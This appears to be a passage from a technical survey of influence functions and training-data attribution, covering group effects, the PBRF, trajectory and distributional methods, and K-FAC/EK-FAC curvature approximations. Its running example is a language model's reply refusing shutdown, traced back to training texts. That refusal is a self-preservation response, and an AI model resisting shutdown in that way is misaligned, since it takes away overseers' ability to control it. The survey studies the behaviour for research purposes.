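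For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 each, removing all three has 21 times the effect of removing one. The three true leave-one-out effects add up to only a seventh of the real effect, and the influence estimates add up to only a tenth. Both sums fall short because the remaining copies hold the fit in place until the last one is removed. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

Removing two points can also raise a prediction less than removing only the more influential one, even if removing either alone would raise it. Once the more influential point is gone, removing the other lowers the prediction. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation and show that it can make a ranking fail even when every individual effect is exactly right.

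An alternative to ranking all examples in one pass is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recompute all the scores and repeat. This procedure detects when a remaining example's effect has changed sign. In experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, it found groups with greater influence than one-pass ranking did at every group size tested. But it can't undo its first choice, so it can still miss a cluster of duplicates whose members look unimportant individually. It also requires refitting the model for every example removed, which rules it out for large language models.

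These failures affect exact leave-one-out effects as well as influence estimates. Sindlinger and colleagues make this point about language models, citing Hu and colleagues together with a 2026 workshop paper by Patel and colleagues on score-based data valuation. Better approximations of the Hessian would not fix these failures, because they come from considering each example alone.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. Write $u_i=H^{-1}g_i$ for the parameter shift associated with example $i$, before dividing by $N$, and $H_q$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss. The estimated change in that loss from removing a group $S$ is then

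$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}g_q^\top u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_q\,u_j.$$

The first sum is the usual influence estimate. The second accounts for the curvature of the query's loss, and is positive for two examples that push the model in similar directions. In logistic regression, two similar inputs contribute positively if they have the same label and negatively if their labels differ. When one adds data to lower the query's loss, the first sum changes sign but the second doesn't, so the second sum penalizes redundant examples.

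The correction does not fix the error in the parameter shift. In the regression on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), removing (3, 6) lowers the loss on (2, 2) by 0.827. The plain estimate is 0.590, and the correction reduces it to 0.485, further from the true value. Correcting only one of two partly offsetting errors can therefore make a particular estimate worse.

In practice, the estimate by Heo and colleagues nevertheless ranked the effects of retraining without whole groups of examples substantially better than summed influence did. This held for all six combinations of data set and model they tested, and the models included ResNet-9. They also used the estimate to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them were redundant. Choosing with the penalty for overlap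 beat the other methods on five of seven tasks.

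## What the scores estimate if not retraining

Influence scores for deep networks often disagree with leave-one-out retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) broke this disagreement into five parts and measured each. They argued that the scores accurately estimate how a trained model would change if one gave a single example more or less weight while keeping the model's other predictions roughly fixed, and that little of the disagreement comes from faulty computation.

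### From retraining to the score

1. **Warm-start gap.** Leave-one-out retraining usually begins from the original random parameters, which is a cold start. The influence formula describes the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, which continues training from there.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
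3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, continuing it without one example also gives the model more practice on all the others. Bae and colleagues regard this extra training as a nuisance and use an objective that removes it.
4. **Linearisation error.** The formula extends a rate of change along a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar algorithms only approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

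The first three are differences between the solutions of different problems, so Bae and colleagues call them gaps instead of errors.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows the warm-start gap. Suppose its two training examples have losses $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-2)^2$. Training ends at $(2, 0)$, where both losses are zero. Without the second example, every point on the line $a+b=2$ is a minimum. A warm start from $(2, 0)$ does not move, because it is already on the line, but gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ changes both parameters equally and stops at $(1, 1)$. The loss on the removed example therefore rises to 0.5 after a cold start and stays at zero after a warm start. The removed example's influence score on itself is also zero, because its gradient at $(2, 0)$ is zero.

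We can illustrate the next three differences with the data 1, 2 and 6. Suppose training stopped at $\theta=2.5$, short of the mean, and we remove the 6 with a damping of 1/3.

| Procedure | Resulting $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the 6, from a cold or warm start | 1.500 |
| Add a penalty for moving away from 2.5 | 1.833 |
| Also replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the predictions | 1.333 |
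| Extend the rate of change along a straight line | 1.625 |

The steps are 0.333, 0.500 and 0.292 in size, but the last value is 0.125 from the first because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. The sum of the step sizes is therefore only an upper limit on the total disagreement.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The third row of the table is an instance of the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs for training example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of those outputs. The PBRF gives the parameters

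$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s),$$

which is the height of the loss at the new outputs above its tangent at the old ones. For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For a language model, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the old and new predictions for the next token. The correct answers drop out in both cases, so the trained model's own predictions serve as the targets.

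The second term changes the weight of the chosen example, with $\epsilon=-1/N$ for removal. The third term penalises changes to the parameters. It matters most in directions that hardly affect the predictions, where the first term has little effect.

When $\epsilon=0$, the first and third terms are zero at $\theta^s$. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual loss for language models are, the first term is never negative and the third is positive everywhere else. So $\theta^s$ is the only minimum, as the classical derivation requires, no matter how early training stopped.

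The rest of the derivation follows the same steps as before. Write $J_i$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs $f_i$ with respect to the parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top\big[\nabla\ell_i(f_i(\theta))-\nabla\ell_i(f_i(\theta^s))\big]+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta)+\lambda(\theta-\theta^s)=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The derivative of $J_i$ multiplies the square bracket, which is zero at $\theta^s$, so it disappears. The derivative of the bracket contributes $H_iJ_i$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_i$ with respect to the outputs. This leaves

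$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s),\qquad G=\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top H_iJ_i .$$

The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The influence score becomes

$$\mathcal I(z_m,z_q)=\nabla L(z_q,\theta^s)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

The ordinary Hessian has a second part, which comes from the curvature of the network's outputs:

$$H=G+\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial y_k}\nabla^2f_{i,k}.$$

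The curvature can be negative because of this second part. In the network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, $G$ has curvatures of 2.42 and 0 at (1.1, 1.1). The second part adds 0.21 to the 2.42 and subtracts 0.21 from the 0, and the resulting negative curvature reversed the sign of the score there.

According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), replacing the Hessian with $G$ and adding damping gives the exact influence for the PBRF rather than for retraining. The computed score differs from the PBRF only because of linearisation and solver errors.

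### How large the five differences are

Bae and colleagues trained a range of models and then deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they ran all the variants and measured the average distance between the models' outputs on the training data. The table shows some of the results, which are comparable only within a row because the outputs have different scales.

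| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

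The three gaps account for nearly all of the difference in every network, although the proximity gap is sometimes tiny. The two-layer transformer has the largest linearisation and solver errors, which together make up about 5% of the total in its row. It was the only language model in the study, so it provides little evidence of how those errors behave at larger scale.

These distances include changes that are the same whichever example one removes, such as the effect of longer training, but correlations ignore them. Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the real changes under each procedure. These are the Spearman correlations for convolutional networks on a tenth of MNIST:

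| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions per network, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so the differences between networks are hard to interpret. The PBRF's advantage is still clear. In small fully connected networks on four data sets, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 with the PBRF and at most 0.12 with cold-start retraining.

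Bae and colleagues also isolated the effect of extra training. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and added the difference between the two sets of parameters to $\theta^s$. On the same four data sets, this gave correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with influence scores computed from the ordinary Hessian, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for only continuing without the example. So a good part of the mismatch with warm-start retraining seems to come from the extra training.

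They also varied the settings of a fully connected network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five differences. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. More damping lowered the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the scores approximated the PBRF more accurately, but the PBRF was further from retraining. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

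### The case for and against a local measure

Someone who asks which texts led a model to refuse a shutdown probably wants to know what the model would have done without them, but the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model. Its derivative equals the damped formula by construction, so a high correlation between the PBRF and the formula's scores shows that the linear extrapolation and the solver work, but not that the PBRF is worth estimating. Grosse and colleagues, who used the PBRF to check their scores for a language model with 810 million parameters, acknowledge that they don't address how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand.

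Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't need the exact result of retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of the images in an MNIST subset and ranked all the images by self-influence, computed from the PBRF. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. They also argue that when training has stopped early, retraining is a less useful measure because it mixes the effect of the example with the effect of training for longer.

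Local sensitivity is also useful as evidence about how a model generalises. The gradient on a text gives the adjustment that training on it would make to the model, given everything the model has already learned. The influence score estimates whether that adjustment carries over to the query when the model's other predictions stay nearly fixed. If extra weight on a story about a lonely computer makes the shutdown reply more probable, the model has learned something from the story that also applies to the reply. This holds even if deleting the story would change nothing because a thousand similar stories remain. Local sensitivity is much weaker evidence about which text caused the behaviour.

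A local measure also misses the effect of any example whose gradient is zero at the end of training. In the example with losses $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-2)^2$, the second training example has a score of zero on every query, yet training from (0, 0) without it ends at different parameters. Similarly, a text could help the model form a general mechanism early in training and have almost no gradient by the end. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and global rearrangements of a model's internal representations. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that scores from the final model can't separate an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning.

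### The effect along the training run

Following an example's contribution through the training run can capture early effects. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ starts at 0 and takes one gradient step on each of the numbers 6, 2 and 1, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the number, so $\theta$ goes to 3, then 2.5, then 1.75. If we skip the step on the 6, $\theta$ ends at 1. The first step moved $\theta$ by 3, but the later steps shrank this effect to 0.75. If the order is 1, 2, 6 instead, skipping the 6 changes the final value by 2.375.

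For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the estimated rise in the query's loss from skipping example $z_m$ at step $t^*$ is

$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z_m,\theta_{t^*}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ the Hessian of the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ the final parameters. Hara and colleagues derived this formula in 2019. Every later step multiplies the example's effect by $I-\eta_tH_t$, so the effect fades quickly in steep directions and persists in flat ones. Computing this product over a long run is expensive, and several methods try to avoid or simplify it.

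TracIn, the 2020 method that sums gradient dot products over the run, leaves the product out. It estimates how much each visit to the example lowered the query's loss at the time. In the toy run, this amounts to counting the first step as a movement of 3, four times its lasting effect. But TracIn doesn't need a curvature matrix, only a few saved checkpoints and the gradients at each one. In its original tests, it was better than influence functions at finding mislabelled images.

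SOURCE, which Bae and three colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. Over $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the example's contribution in a direction with curvature $\lambda_j$ is then proportional to

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\lambda_j)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^K}{\lambda_j}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $K=1{,}000$, this is 1.0 for a curvature of 1, about 9.5 for a curvature of 0.01, and 10 in a flat direction. Influence functions with a damping of 0.1 give 0.91, 9.1 and 10. A short training run therefore works much like damping, which gives one way to interpret the damping constant. SOURCE needs a curvature approximation for every segment, so it takes a few times as much computation as an influence function. Its developers reported better predictions of retraining, especially for models that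 had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by differentiating backwards through the entire training run. One pass gives the effect of every training example on one query, but it takes at least as much computation as training the model again. The run must be exactly repeatable. Ilyas and Engstrom reported nearly perfect agreement with retraining when they removed a small part of the training data and kept the same random seed.

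An exact derivative is still only a linear estimate, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied how far such estimates go wrong. Their reference was a rerun of the same training trajectory with one example missing from one update, so differences between random seeds played no part. They first fixed a mismatch in the formula, which assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Their corrected version tracks how a missing example alters those averages. These are the Spearman correlations with the reruns, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested:

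| Model and data | Plain formula, high rate | Corrected, high rate | Plain formula, low rate | Corrected, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but large errors remained at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to the linear approximation of the change in the parameters. This error builds up over the steps between the missing update and the end of training. Effects from early in a long run are therefore the hardest to estimate, though they are the main reason to follow the run.

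### The distribution of trained models

A trajectory method describes one training run, and another seed would have produced a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the whole distribution of outcomes that training on a data set can produce. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distributions of some output with and without that example in the training data. One can compare the two distributions' means or variances, or compute the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

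The choice matters because an example can change the spread without changing the average. Suppose every run trained with a certain text gives the shutdown reply a probability of about 50%, while without the text half the runs give it 10% and half give it 90%. The text's mean effect is about zero, but its effect on any single run is large. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression. Removing the point with the greatest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different point had the greatest effect on the mean.

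Training several models on the full data and shifting each one by its estimated response to removing an example gives an estimate of the distribution of models trained without it. The response can be computed during training. Each step multiplies it by $I-\eta_tH_t$ and, when the example is in the batch, adds the learning rate times the example's gradient, up to a constant factor. The memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the run, but each example or group needs its own response vector and a Hessian-vector product at every step. Shifting each finished model by its ordinary influence estimate takes less computation.

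They prove that the two options converge if the learning rate shrinks towards zero, training settles quickly enough into a local minimum, the nonzero curvatures there are not arbitrarily small, and the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions. The response then approaches the influence estimate with the flat directions left out of the inverse, plus a component in those directions that depends on the history of the run. The theorem needs neither convexity nor a unique minimum. It excludes the earlier case of the network with $ab=1$ and a new example with gradient (1, 0), because that gradient has a component along the curve of minima and the response grows without limit.

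On a small regression task on concrete strength, the correlation between the two options reached about 90% late in training. The flat directions hardly mattered there because the prediction gradients had only a tiny component along them. On MNIST, the method identified training images whose removal reduced the variance of a prediction, and retraining confirmed the reduction. These are small models trained for a long time, so it's less clear how closely the theorem would describe a language model whose training stops well short of convergence.

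Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the failures of leave-one-out tests to noise between seeds rather than to the influence estimates. This is compatible with the PBRF explanation, since seed noise is one reason a model retrained from scratch can end up far from one retrained starting from the already trained weights.

### Covariance under a local posterior

Kreer and colleagues also use a distribution over parameters, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one trained model. Its density is

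$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\left(-\sum_iL(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right),$$

which Bayesian statisticians would call a local posterior. Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards the trained model. If one increases the weight of $z_m$ in the sum, the expected loss on the query falls at a rate equal to the covariance of the two losses:

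$$\mathcal I_{\text{Bayes}}(z_m,z_q)=\operatorname{Cov}_p\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big).$$

A positive value means that the two losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary. (Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

For the data 1, 2 and 6 with no pull, the density is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The covariance between the losses on 6 and on the query 5 is 2.06. The classical score was 6, and dividing it by the number of training examples, 3, gives 2. The extra 0.06 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical score leaves out. Kreer and colleagues show more generally that the damped influence function is the leading term of the covariance.

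The random walk that samples the parameters takes small gradient steps with added noise, and it works for any differentiable network. The samples also give the covariance between every pair of tokens. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the most strongly linked pairs of tokens included "She" and "elle", and "3" and "three". In an image classifier, the method and the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used picked out similar or identical training images. Kreer and colleagues report that the method often predicted the results of retraining better than standard influence functions.

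With 1,000 samples, every candidate text has to go through the model 1,000 times, so the method suits a small set of candidates better than a search through a pretraining corpus. Its accuracy depends on how well the random walk explores the neighbourhood. The usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks, so more samples won't necessarily remove the error.

| Target and method | Main assumptions | Storage | Cost |
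|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF: damped influence function | Loss convex in the outputs; small change in weight | Final parameters, plus any curvature approximation | One inverse product per query and one gradient per training example |
| Training run: TracIn | Later steps don't alter an example's effect | A few checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| Training run: SOURCE | Constant gradients and curvature within each segment | Checkpoints and curvature approximations for each segment | A few times that of an influence function |
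| Training run: MAGIC | Exactly repeatable run; small change in weight | Data order and enough checkpoints to replay the run | At least one training run per query |
| Distribution of trained models: shifted by influence estimates | Training settles into local minima; no gradient in flat directions | Final parameters of several runs | Several training runs, with influence estimates for each |
| Local posterior: covariance of losses | Random walk explores the neighbourhood well | Loss on every example at every sample | One pass over all examples per sample |

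## Approximating the inverse Hessian of a language model

LiSSA needs a long run for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead replaced the curvature matrix with an approximation that they could invert once per model and reuse for every query.

The obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters, so its block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill more than a petabyte, and a large model has many such weight matrices. K-FAC approximates the block using two smaller matrices, which have 33.6 million entries in total and take up about 134 megabytes.

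### K-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It relies on the fact that a layer's gradient is the outer product of two lists of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to output $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. A small change in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $s_i$ by $a_j$ times as much, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $g_ia_j$, and the gradient for the whole layer is $ga^\top$. For the large matrix above, two lists of 4,096 numbers therefore determine all 16.8 million derivatives.

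The curvature between two weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ in the same layer is the average of the product of their derivatives, $g_ia_j\,g_ka_l$. (This holds if one computes the gradients in a particular way, explained below.) K-FAC makes two assumptions about these averages. It sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. Within a block, it treats the activations as independent of the output gradients, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

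$$\mathbb E[a_ja_l\,g_ig_k]\approx\mathbb E[a_ja_l]\;\mathbb E[g_ig_k].$$

If we collect the averages in two matrices, $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$, the layer's block is approximately $A\otimes S$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $S$. To invert a Kronecker product, one inverts each factor. Multiplying the inverse by a query gradient, written as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as $W$, gives

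$$S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

With two inputs and two outputs, we can do this by hand. Let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ divides the first column by 4, and multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides the second row by 9, so

$$S^{-1}VA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.083&0.333\end{pmatrix}.$$

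The bottom-left weight has a large typical activation and a large typical gradient, so its curvature is $4\times9=36$. Its entry therefore shrinks from 3 to 0.083, while the 3 next to it shrinks only to 0.333.

### What the two assumptions leave out

Activations and gradients are not independent, so K-FAC can overestimate or underestimate the curvature. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and both $a$ and $g$ are 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. The true curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ and gets $2\times2=4$. If $g$ is instead 0 whenever $a$ is 2, and 2 whenever $a$ is 0, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

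Ignoring the curvature between layers can make a flat direction look curved. An example is a two-layer network that multiplies its input by the weight $a$ and then by the weight $b$. At $a=b=1$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian has a curvature of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), where the changes in the two layers compensate for each other. Keeping only the diagonal gives a curvature of 1 in both directions. With damping of 0.1, this reduces the inverse Hessian's eigenvalue along the flat direction from 10 to 0.91, and the self-influence of a gradient of (1, 0) from 5.2 to 0.91.

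Ignoring this curvature also lets researchers see which layers contribute most to the score, because the score becomes a sum with one term for each layer.

### Sampled labels and summed tokens

The average product of gradients equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian only if one samples the next tokens from the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to the token's logit, the number that the model converts into this probability, is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, whichever token comes next in the training text. The gradient is −0.1 if the token appears and 0.9 if it doesn't. Sampling from the model therefore gives an average squared gradient of $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which matches the curvature. Using the training text instead gives 0.01 if the token appears, which is nine times too small, or 0.81 if it doesn't, which is nine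 times too large.

To fit the approximation, one runs the real text through the model, samples a next token at every position, and computes the gradient as if the samples were the correct answers. The sampled tokens don't go back into the model as input. Grosse and colleagues show that this is the right procedure, though they acknowledge that it may look odd for the answers not to match the text. The loss also has to be summed over the tokens of a sequence, not averaged.

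This sum creates another problem. K-FAC's derivation assumes that a gradient is one outer product, but a layer of a language model uses the same weights at every token, so its gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_ta_t^\top.$$

The curvature for the sequence is $T$ times the curvature for one token if the terms are unrelated and average to zero, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. For the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, these factors are 512 and 262,144. Rescaling the whole matrix can't fix this if some directions are more correlated across tokens than others. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles might be largely independent from token to token, while those related to a text's topic would be correlated over long stretches.

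### EK-FAC

The eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, called EK-FAC, deals with part of this problem. The eigenvalues of $A\otimes S$ are the products of the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. In the small example, these are

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\36&9\end{pmatrix},$$

arranged to match the weights. The second row has to be nine times the first, whatever the data look like. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but makes a second pass over the data to measure the curvature along each one. It projects every sampled gradient onto the eigenvector and averages the squares. If this gives 12 instead of 36 for the bottom-left weight, that entry of the result becomes $3/12=0.25$ instead of 0.083.

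In this second pass, Grosse and colleagues use the full gradient of each sequence, summed over its tokens. The measured eigenvalues therefore reflect correlations between tokens, which the first-pass fit of $A$ and $S$ left out. But the eigenvectors stay the same, so EK-FAC still misses any curvature that isn't aligned with them.

Heo and colleagues note that EK-FAC is provably at least as accurate as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors over the matrix's entries. A smaller sum doesn't guarantee a more accurate inverse. For example, estimating a curvature of 0.01 as 0.02 adds only 0.0001 to that sum, but without damping it halves that direction's weight in the inverse, from 100 to 50.

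Damping is simple to apply once the eigenvalues are known, because one adds the constant to each of them. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. The corrected eigenvalues in the example are 4, 1, 12 and 9, with an average of 6.5, so the damping is 0.65 and the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2/4.65&1/1.65\\3/12.65&3/9.65\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.430&0.606\\0.237&0.311\end{pmatrix}.$$

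The entry with the lowest curvature changes the most, from 1 to 0.606.

This damping is very light compared with Klochkov and Liu's for OPT 1.3B, which was more than 500,000 times that model's average eigenvalue. The models differ, but Grosse and colleagues' scores probably correct for curvature in many more directions.

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores $M^2+P^2$ numbers for the eigenvectors and $MP$ for the eigenvalues. This is three times the number of weights if $M$ and $P$ are equal, and 5.25 times if one is four times the other. To fit the 52-billion-parameter model in memory, Grosse and colleagues split each of $A$ and $S$ into two diagonal blocks and ignored the entries outside them, which halved the memory for these matrices. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores correlated slightly less well with those from the full version.

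### Which weights the approximation covers

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP weights and treated the rest as fixed. They point out that the MLPs contain most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence, such as those involving induction heads, which are part of the attention layers.

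*Steering by Influence* still has this restriction in 2026, on the grounds that the query, key and value projections in an attention layer are not a clear stack of linear maps. However, each projection is a matrix multiplication, so its gradient is also a sum of outer products and one can compute the same two factors for it. These factors leave out the curvature between the projections, just as K-FAC leaves out the curvature between layers. Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC for linear layers throughout their GPT-2-style models, not only those in the MLPs.

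### How well EK-FAC matched the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC scores match the PBRF, the small adjustment to a trained model that damped scores are meant to approximate. They used two regression and three image data sets, training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and networks with two hidden layers on the others. For each data set, they chose ten test examples and 500 random training examples, optimised the PBRF objective until it converged, and measured the correlation between the scores and the resulting changes. They did the same with the gradient dot product and with LiSSA, which they ran for as many steps as there were training examples.

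EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did on every task, and EK-FAC was consistently competitive with LiSSA. EK-FAC took at least an order of magnitude less time than LiSSA for the ten test examples, including the time to fit the approximation. Its speed advantage grows with the number of queries, because it needs only a few matrix multiplications per query.

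The same pattern held for the language model with 810 million parameters. The test used five queries, including the shutdown reply, and Grosse and colleagues could only approximate the PBRF by running a large number of optimisation steps. They also searched 100,000 training sequences for the one that most influenced the completion "the Consumer Price Index" after "Inflation is often measured using". EK-FAC's top result was an article about Social Security that mentions inflation and the index, while the gradient dot product's was a glossary of terms for damaged cars.

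The comparison with LiSSA is useful because LiSSA makes neither of K-FAC's assumptions. But it doesn't show that the assumptions are harmless, because a LiSSA run that stops too early has its own error, and the two methods could reach similar correlations for different reasons.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of models that process both images and text, checks EK-FAC more directly. In settings small enough to write out the curvature matrix, EK-FAC reached a cosine similarity of between 0.997 and 0.9996 with the exact calculation when it used the gradients of whole examples, as in Grosse and colleagues' second pass. Neither this check nor the comparison with the PBRF involves retraining a model.

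### Does better curvature give better attribution?

A more accurate Hessian may not improve predictions of retraining, because the influence formula describes a small local change, which may differ from the effect of retraining.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter* on networks small enough for the whole Hessian to be computed. The networks had one to eight hidden layers and learned to classify 1,617 images of digits, each 8 pixels wide. They computed influence with five matrices, each a simplification of the one before: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. They measured the error of each approximation $\hat H$ by how far $H\hat H^{-1}v$ was from $v$ for the training gradients $v$, which would be zero for a perfect inverse.

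Hong and colleagues measured attribution quality with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data and records each retrained model's output on a query. Adding up the attribution scores of the examples in a subset gives a predicted output, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. They used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset to average out the noise between seeds, for a total of 5,000 models per setting.

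The more accurate matrices generally gave better attribution. The Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which was followed by the version without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The next table divides the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC into the contributions of the four simplifications, for networks with eight hidden layers. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

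| Simplification | 10 epochs: error | 10 epochs: LDS loss | 100 epochs: error | 100 epochs: LDS loss | 1,000 epochs: error | 1,000 epochs: LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Drop curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvalues too | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

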